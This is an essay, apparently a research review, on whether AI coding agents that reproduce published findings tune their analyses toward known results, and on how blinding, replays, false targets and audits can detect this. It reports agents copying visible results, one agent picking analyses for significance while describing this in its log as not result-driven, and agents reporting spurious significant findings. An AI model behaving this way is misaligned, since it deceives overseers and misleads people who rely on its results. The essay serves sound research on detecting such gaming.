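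Each agent went through the tasks three times, giving 162 answers. The percentages correspond to the following counts.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Names visible, right | 162 | 162 |
| Names removed, right | 144 | 124 |
| Names removed, wrong | 16 | 11 |
| Names removed, no answer | 2 | 27 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that a test with visible names doesn't distinguish reproducing a result from retrieving it. The perfect scores support this conclusion, because an agent that remembers the answer doesn't need working code. Codex failed to get the code working in one task out of six when names were hidden, but it never failed when they were visible.

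But most of Codex's fall is unfinished runs, and a title can help an agent understand what a confusing set of files is for. Giving Codex the whole paper also reduced its failures on the team's own benchmark. Removing names from scripts and folders can break code that refers to them. The scores alone can't separate these explanations from memory, but a record of whether the agent ran the analysis before answering could. Claude Code's fall is smaller but harder to explain by failed runs, since only 2 of its 18 lost answers were missing.

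The comparison shows that a reproduction score can be too high when the agent knows which paper it is working on, because an agent that remembered the published answers would look better at its job than it was. None of this shows that an agent was pulled towards a wrong number, since the published answers in CORE-Bench are correct.

Removing names doesn't always hide the paper, either. For their benchmark, Alizadeh and colleagues had three assistants clean the files by hand, then had Claude Code search for anything they had missed. It found authors' names in folder paths and links to personal repositories. Claude Code and Codex later tried to identify the 54 papers from the cleaned files. Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for 6 papers, and Codex did so for none. Neither agent did noticeably worse on papers published after its training data ended, which suggests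 that memory contributed little to those scores.

### Reproducing a paper with its results blanked out

A stricter test hides the results and the original code as well. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) used 48 papers from economics and political science that human researchers had already reproduced. In early versions of the system, the agents could see the results and "would often copy them directly".

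In the final system, one language model reads the paper and is told to describe its methods without giving any results or conclusions. The team checks the table descriptions for stray numerals. Another model copies each table and blanks every value and every star marking statistical significance, leaving only the row and column labels. The agent gets the description, the empty tables and the data. It writes a program to fill each table, and the team compares the results with the original tables cell by cell.

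The agent could still cheat, because the paper and the original code were on the same computer, outside the folder where it was allowed to work. A program therefore checked every file path and web address the agent had used, and a language model reviewed each run. The team inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated those with leaks. There was a separate check for results that the agent had typed in without calculating them. Blinding Schlamminger was simpler, because Abbott only had to keep an envelope from him.

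The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, got the sign of a coefficient right about 91% of the time. More than 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 of the original standard errors from the published value. These figures cover only the coefficients it produced, but they are hard to attribute to tuning because the agent had no published value to tune towards.

Hiding the results also has a drawback, because a paper's tables often contain information that its text leaves out. One paper didn't explain how its data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that Democrats were party 100, and GPT-5.4 assumed, correctly, that they were party 200. An agent that could see the printed coefficients could have tried both codes and kept the one that reproduced them. That would have led to the right code here, but it could have led to the wrong one if the printed coefficient had been wrong.

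Hiding the published number also makes it possible to see how much an agent's results vary between runs. Kohler and colleagues had each of two agents repeat 20 of the papers three times. Between two runs by the same agent, the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error in 25% to 32% of cases. If agents could see the published number and kept working until they matched it, this variation would largely disappear from their reports, as it did in the model of anchored laboratories, even though the analysis would be no more certain.

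### What an agent can still guess

Hiding a famous number from a language model is pointless because the model already knows it. An agent asked to calculate the electron's charge from oil-drop data knows it should get 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. For less famous results, Kohler and colleagues compared five papers published before the models' training data ended with five published afterwards. They found no significant difference in performance, but ten papers are too few to rule out a difference. They also argue that a memorised result would be hard to use, because the agent has to write code that produces it. As with Replica's well-known papers, this reduces the concern about copying more than the concern that an agent will tune its analysis to match the known result.

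An agent can also know the expected direction of a result without knowing its size. The methods descriptions state each paper's research question, which often suggests what its authors hoped to find. Yang's agents saw no published number, but they changed how long they searched depending on whether a single label was "alcohol" or "vaccine". In the papers that Kohler and colleagues used, an agent that always guessed a positive coefficient would have been right about the sign 68% of the time. Deleting a result from one place may also leave it in another, as when Replica removes a figure but keeps the text that discusses it.

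Training gives repeated feedback, which can undermine hiding the number. NIST opened its envelope only once. If Abbott had instead told Schlamminger every month whether his latest G was within 0.01% of the French value, Schlamminger could have kept making changes until the answer was yes, even with the number in the envelope still secret. A reproduction reward gives this kind of feedback whenever it scores an attempt against a hidden target.

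In the invented example from earlier, the data give an effect of 0.12, but 3.25% of defensible specifications happen to match the published 0.18. An agent that can't see the target and submits one specification has a 3.25% chance of matching it. If training scores eight independent attempts at the paper, the chance of at least one match is 23%, and if it returns to the paper 20 times, with eight attempts each time, the chance is above 99%. Each accidental match earns the reward, and training makes the choices behind it more likely next time. The target can therefore leak quickly through the reward, moving the model towards the wrong number even though no single attempt involves tuning.

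A graded reward would speed this up, because a result of 0.14 would score better than one of 0.12, and the model could learn which direction raises its score. Using each paper only once would keep the model from learning individual targets, but it could still learn what published results usually look like. If papers tend to report large, statistically significant effects, a model could learn to prefer specifications that produce them and apply that preference to papers it has never seen.

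Developers could instead copy the physicists and hide the agent's own result. Suppose they multiply the outcome in a dataset by a secret factor of 1.7. In an ordinary linear regression, the effect of 0.12 then appears as 0.204, and an agent that has read the whole paper can't tell from this number whether its real result matches the printed 0.18. The agent would submit its finished code, and the grader would run it once on the real data.

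The disguise would have to cover more than the coefficient. Multiplying the outcome scales the coefficient and its standard error equally, so their ratio stays the same, and the agent could compare its statistical significance with the paper's. If the paper prints the average outcome, the agent could divide the average in its own data by the printed one and recover the factor of 1.7.

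## Can a tuned match be told from an independent one?

If developers could reliably detect tuning, they could refuse to reward it, and training agents on published results would be much less risky. A matching number doesn't show how an agent reached it, but developers can rerun the agent with no memory of its first attempt, change the data or the published number, and see whether its choices change too. Historians can't rerun Wadlund's 1928 work with a different published value from Millikan, so they have to look for anchoring in the scatter and drift of published values.

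### Replaying an agent on new data

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) uses resets to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. The method concerns statistical significance, which researchers usually claim when a p-value is below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. That probability is correct only if the researcher chose the analysis without looking at the results. An agent that tries many analyses and reports the best one will get small p-values from noise.

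The agent first analyses the full data and reports a p-value, p. The researchers then draw random subsamples of the data and run the agent's final code on each, which takes very little computing time. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the code gives a p-value of p or less, and the rest. Fresh copies of the agent then get the original prompt with one subsample each, and the researchers count how many choose the same analysis as the first agent. If the choice doesn't depend on the result, the analysis should come up equally often in both groups.

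The selection multiplier, λ, measures the difference:

λ = (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is p or less) / (overall chance of choosing it).

If there is no real effect, a sound analysis gives a p-value of p or less on a fraction p of datasets. If the agent is λ times as likely to choose the analysis on those datasets as on datasets overall, they make up a fraction p × λ of the datasets on which it chooses that analysis, so the corrected p-value is p × λ. If λ is 1, no correction is needed.

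In one test, GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, received survey data from 46 countries and a request from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression on six questions about welfare and chose the one about support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". More immigration was associated with less support (p = 0.0123). In its log, the agent had called its look at the other questions a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

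The replays contradict that description. The agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples, or 15.8%, and on 32 of 500 others, or 6.4%. With no real effect, only 1.23% of datasets would be favourable, so the overall rate is

0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4% = 6.52%,

and λ is 15.8 / 6.52, or 2.42. This raises the p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299, which is still below 0.05. The agent had let the result influence its choice, but the finding survived the correction.

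Gunsilius and colleagues also generated 100 datasets for a fictional trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding from each. An analysis planned in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result for 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol for 88% and GPT-6-Luna for 98%. After the correction, 5.1% of GPT-6-Luna's results were significant.

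The correction took many replays, 640 per dataset, and it also misses some real effects. When the team gave the programme a modest real effect, a test planned in advance detected it in 79% of datasets and the corrected test, run with fewer replays, in about half. For 19 of Luna's 99 usable datasets with no effect, no replay chose the original analysis, so the team couldn't estimate λ.

The method also assumes that the researcher writes the prompt without seeing any results, and that the data consist of independent units, such as people or countries, so that a subsample resembles a smaller fresh dataset. The agent's test must give correct p-values when nobody has selected it. The agent must also choose the original analysis reasonably often, and its preference for favourable results must be at least as strong on subsamples as on the full data.

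The last assumption, which the team calls "trust your agent", is that the agent carries out its chosen analysis correctly and describes it truthfully. The method depends on this because each replay compares its own analysis with a description of the original. This assumption is the hardest to accept in a search for tuning, since a model trained to produce matches might also learn to describe its work misleadingly. The team recommends having a stronger model check the comparisons, and did so in a second application.

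That application used data from David Card and Alan Krueger's famous 1994 study of minimum wages in fast-food restaurants. Luna's λ was 1.72, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's was almost exactly 1. Sonnet looked at about 30 results and declined to lead with the most significant. It sometimes recognised the study, but disguising the data barely changed its λ. The same model reported significant effects in 74% of the trials that had no real effect, so passing the test on one task doesn't show how an agent will behave on another.

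### From significance to a published number

λ measures a pull towards significance, and a published number can pull the other way. If a paper reports an effect of 0.18, an agent tuning towards it would pass over a specification that gives 0.25, even if the larger estimate is more significant. If the paper reports no effect, the agent would avoid significance altogether.

Researchers could adapt the replays by counting a result as favourable when it matches the published number. They would keep that number fixed as the target and compare subsamples where a specification's estimate falls within the tolerance of 0.18 with subsamples where it doesn't. If the agent chose the specification in 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, its choice would depend on the match. However, estimates from a subsample a tenth the size of the full data have standard errors about three times as large, so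 few would land close to the target, and it is simpler to change the target instead.

### False targets

In a false-target test, experimenters give many copies of an agent the same data and question. Some copies see a paper with a false low number, some see one with a false high number, and some see no number. The pull of the published value is then

anchoring index = (average report with high target − average report with low target) / (high target − low target).

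An index of 0 means the target made no difference, and 1 means the reports moved as far as the targets. Suppose the false targets are 0.06 and 0.18 and the average reports are 0.115 and 0.139. The index is (0.139 − 0.115) / (0.18 − 0.06) = 0.024 / 0.12 = 0.20, so the reports moved a fifth as far as the targets.

Calculating w, the strength of the pull, doesn't require knowing the right answer. In the earlier formula, an anchored report is m + w(a − m), where m is the unanchored result and a is the published value. Subtracting the report for a low published value from the report for a high one cancels m, and dividing the difference by the gap between the two published values gives w.

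The copies with no target show whether the pull is equally strong in both directions. If they averaged 0.12, the low target lowered the reports by 0.005 and the high target raised them by 0.019, although both targets were 0.06 away from that average. The index of 0.20 would then be the average of an 8% pull downwards and a 32% pull upwards. An agent that expects published effects to be large might behave like this.

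Different behavior can also produce the same average. An index of 0.20 could mean that every copy moved a fifth of the way to its target, or that one copy in five reported the target exactly and the rest ignored it. A reward for reproduction would give most copies in the first case nothing, and would give full reward to those that reported the target exactly in the second. Experimenters therefore need to publish the individual reports and read the records to find out which copies tuned their analyses, which copied the number, and which only checked unwelcome results more carefully.

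The number of runs also matters. If single reports scatter by 0.04, as the specifications did in the earlier invented example, the index would have a standard error of about 0.11 with 20 copies per target. That is too large to distinguish 0.20 from zero reliably. With 100 copies per target, the standard error would be about 0.05.

The agents should be told to report only results from their own data. Otherwise they could have a legitimate reason to move towards the target, because a published estimate is evidence and an analyst asked for the best overall estimate should give it some weight. The false numbers also have to be plausible and agree with the rest of the paper. An agent that recognises the study, or notices that the abstract contradicts the table, could ignore the target for reasons that wouldn't apply to an ordinary paper.

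Some experiments come close to this design. Alizadeh and colleagues showed agents the paper or withheld it, but used only correct published numbers. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other had to find no relationship. Both could vary the sample, the weighting and the control variables within defensible limits.

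The first agent found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second found a score 0.005 points higher (p = 0.855). The difference shows how far defensible choices can move a result. But this was one pair of agents, each told outright what to find, and without a third agent that had no goal, we can't tell which of the two results moved further.

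Misprints offer another partial test. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) reports 20 tables whose numbers differ from what the released materials produce. They come from 13 software engineering papers, all of which had earned a conference badge for reusable materials. In one table, a transcription error had turned 0.15 into 1.15. An agent that ran the released code correctly would get 0.15, so one that reported 1.15 would have copied the number or forced the match. Each misprint provides only one false target, but experimenters could compare agents that see the misprint with agents that don't.

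Experimenters should compare the reported results as well as the methods. Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents a belief about immigration. It changed several of the agents' choices in different directions, such as which countries and survey years to include, but hardly moved the average estimate. A reader who compared only the methods might have concluded that the belief had biased the results.

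Developers could also use false targets during training, by mixing altered papers into the training set and penalising agents for matching them. In the earlier example, an agent that tries 100 specifications is about 30 times as likely to match a wrong target as one that tries a single specification, so it would incur the penalty far more often. This works only while the model can't tell altered papers from genuine ones. Otherwise it could learn to tune only on the genuine ones.

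An index measured on one model may be a poor guide to the next. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Miao's team gave agents opposite beliefs about immigration, and got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 18 agents with the anti-immigration belief, 13 found a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 with the opposite belief found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that fitted its assigned belief. But in the employment trials, GPT-6-Luna selected strongly for significance when asked for a compelling finding.

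### Anchoring in language models

Researchers have tested language models with numbers that are deliberately too high or too low, though mostly by asking for estimates rather than analyses. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, adapts an index that Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced for people in 1995. For each factual question, the anchors are the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. In some prompts the number is attributed to a random generator, and in others to a reliable reference source. Comparing the two distinguishes the effect of seeing any number from the effect of trusting its source. A published result is more like the reliable source.

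Jhang uses the logarithms of the anchors and estimates, which suits quantities of very different sizes. Effects in social science can be zero or negative, so the plain difference works better for them. Jhang also points out that a model may reasonably ignore both anchors if it can produce the exact answer without them.

Earlier findings are mixed. According to Jhang's summary, two teams found weaker anchoring in reasoning models, while a third found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore the number. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six open-source models and found that answers mostly shifted towards the anchor, though the size of the shift varied widely between models.

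Resistance to an anchor doesn't prove that an answer is accurate, because an agent that ignores a false target may be confident in another wrong number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models that were confident but wrong could resist anchors, while models with low confidence followed them even when their own answers were accurate.

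An agent that reproduces a paper has data to work with, so a published number can affect its result only through what the agent tries, checks and reports. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* is the closest of these studies to that situation, because its agents gather evidence before answering. Its anchor is the order of the search results, and the estimated effect ranges from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These studies make anchoring by a published number plausible, but their figures can't replace an index measured on reproduction tasks.

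### Auditing the code and the numbers

Replays and false targets can measure a tendency only over many runs. To reward an agent, developers have to judge each attempt, which requires auditing what the agent did.

Copying is the easiest shortcut to catch. Baek and Pradel's agent, Artisan, writes a script to regenerate a table from a paper's released code and data. The agent sees the table with its digits replaced by question marks. A language model judge reads the script and checks whether it computes the results or just copies them. When Baek and Pradel removed this judge, the number of scripts that copied results rose from 2 to 21 out of 60.

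The judge correctly classified 73 of 90 scripts as full reproductions, partial ones or copies, but it failed to flag 3 of the 30 copies. Because it can't run the code, it also mistook a freshly computed file for a saved one. Tuning is harder for it to detect. A separate program shows the agent which entries already match, so the agent could keep changing its script until the rest match too. The final script would still compute its numbers, but it wouldn't show how many earlier versions had failed.

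Auditors can also check whether each number in a paper came from the experiment it describes. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined papers that AI agents had written about open research problems. Human readers found 53 numbers without proper support in a sample of 18 papers. Only 6 were missing from the agents' files, while the other 47 were in the files but came from the wrong place. For example, one agent reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another took a number from a line that recorded how long a step had run. After adjusting for how it sampled the numbers, the team estimates that 81% of unsupported numbers come from the wrong place in the files.

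Searching the files for a number is therefore almost useless. Such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The team's checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered values, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583, and accepts the original number only if it fits better than all ten. Of the 85 numbers it accepted, 78 were properly supported.

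However, the checker confirms only about a third of the supported numbers, so failing the check is poor evidence of misconduct. A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place. In a separate comparison, the two methods were right about 51 of the 52 numbers they both accepted.

Neither method would catch a carefully tuned match. If an agent tries 100 specifications and saves the one that gives 0.18, the number comes from the right file and run, and the paper may describe that run accurately. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that tracing a number to its source doesn't show that the experiment was sound.

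Reviewing the method has the same weakness. In the minimum-wage application, a reviewing model rated 98.5% of Luna's analyses methodologically sound. Yet the agents were between 2 and 12.6 times as likely to choose a particular measure of employment, or way of handling restaurant chains, when that choice gave the most significant result. Each choice was defensible on its own, and only the replays showed that the results had influenced the choices.

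An auditor looking for tuning therefore needs the whole history of the run. Almost 98% of the minimum-wage replays ran an analysis before writing any script to a file, so the saved code alone would leave out part of the search. The agent's own count is also unreliable, since the number of tests GPT-6.1-Sol reported running ranged from 6 to 194 across subsamples. A log of every command gives a better count but may not show why the agent made a choice, because the GPT models return only summaries of their reasoning.

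A log can also show whether the agent saw the target during its run, though not what the model remembers from training. The auditing rules in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) give an agent no credit for independently finding a result that it had already read in the source paper. Only a departure from the paper counts as evidence of independence. This stops auditors from mistaking a copied answer for a replication, but it also denies credit to an agent that read the paper and then did honest work.

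Developers can forbid agents from tuning their estimates toward the published value. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), an agent first estimates a paper's main result. If its estimate differs from the published one by more than 10%, and by more than rounding could explain, a second agent checks the data and code for errors, but may not look for specifications that bring the estimate closer to the published value. This prevents tuning at that stage if the agent obeys, but the scrutiny is still unequal, because the second agent never checks estimates within 10% of the published one, where a bug may have produced the match. Checking a random sample of the matching results just as thoroughly would reduce this imbalance.
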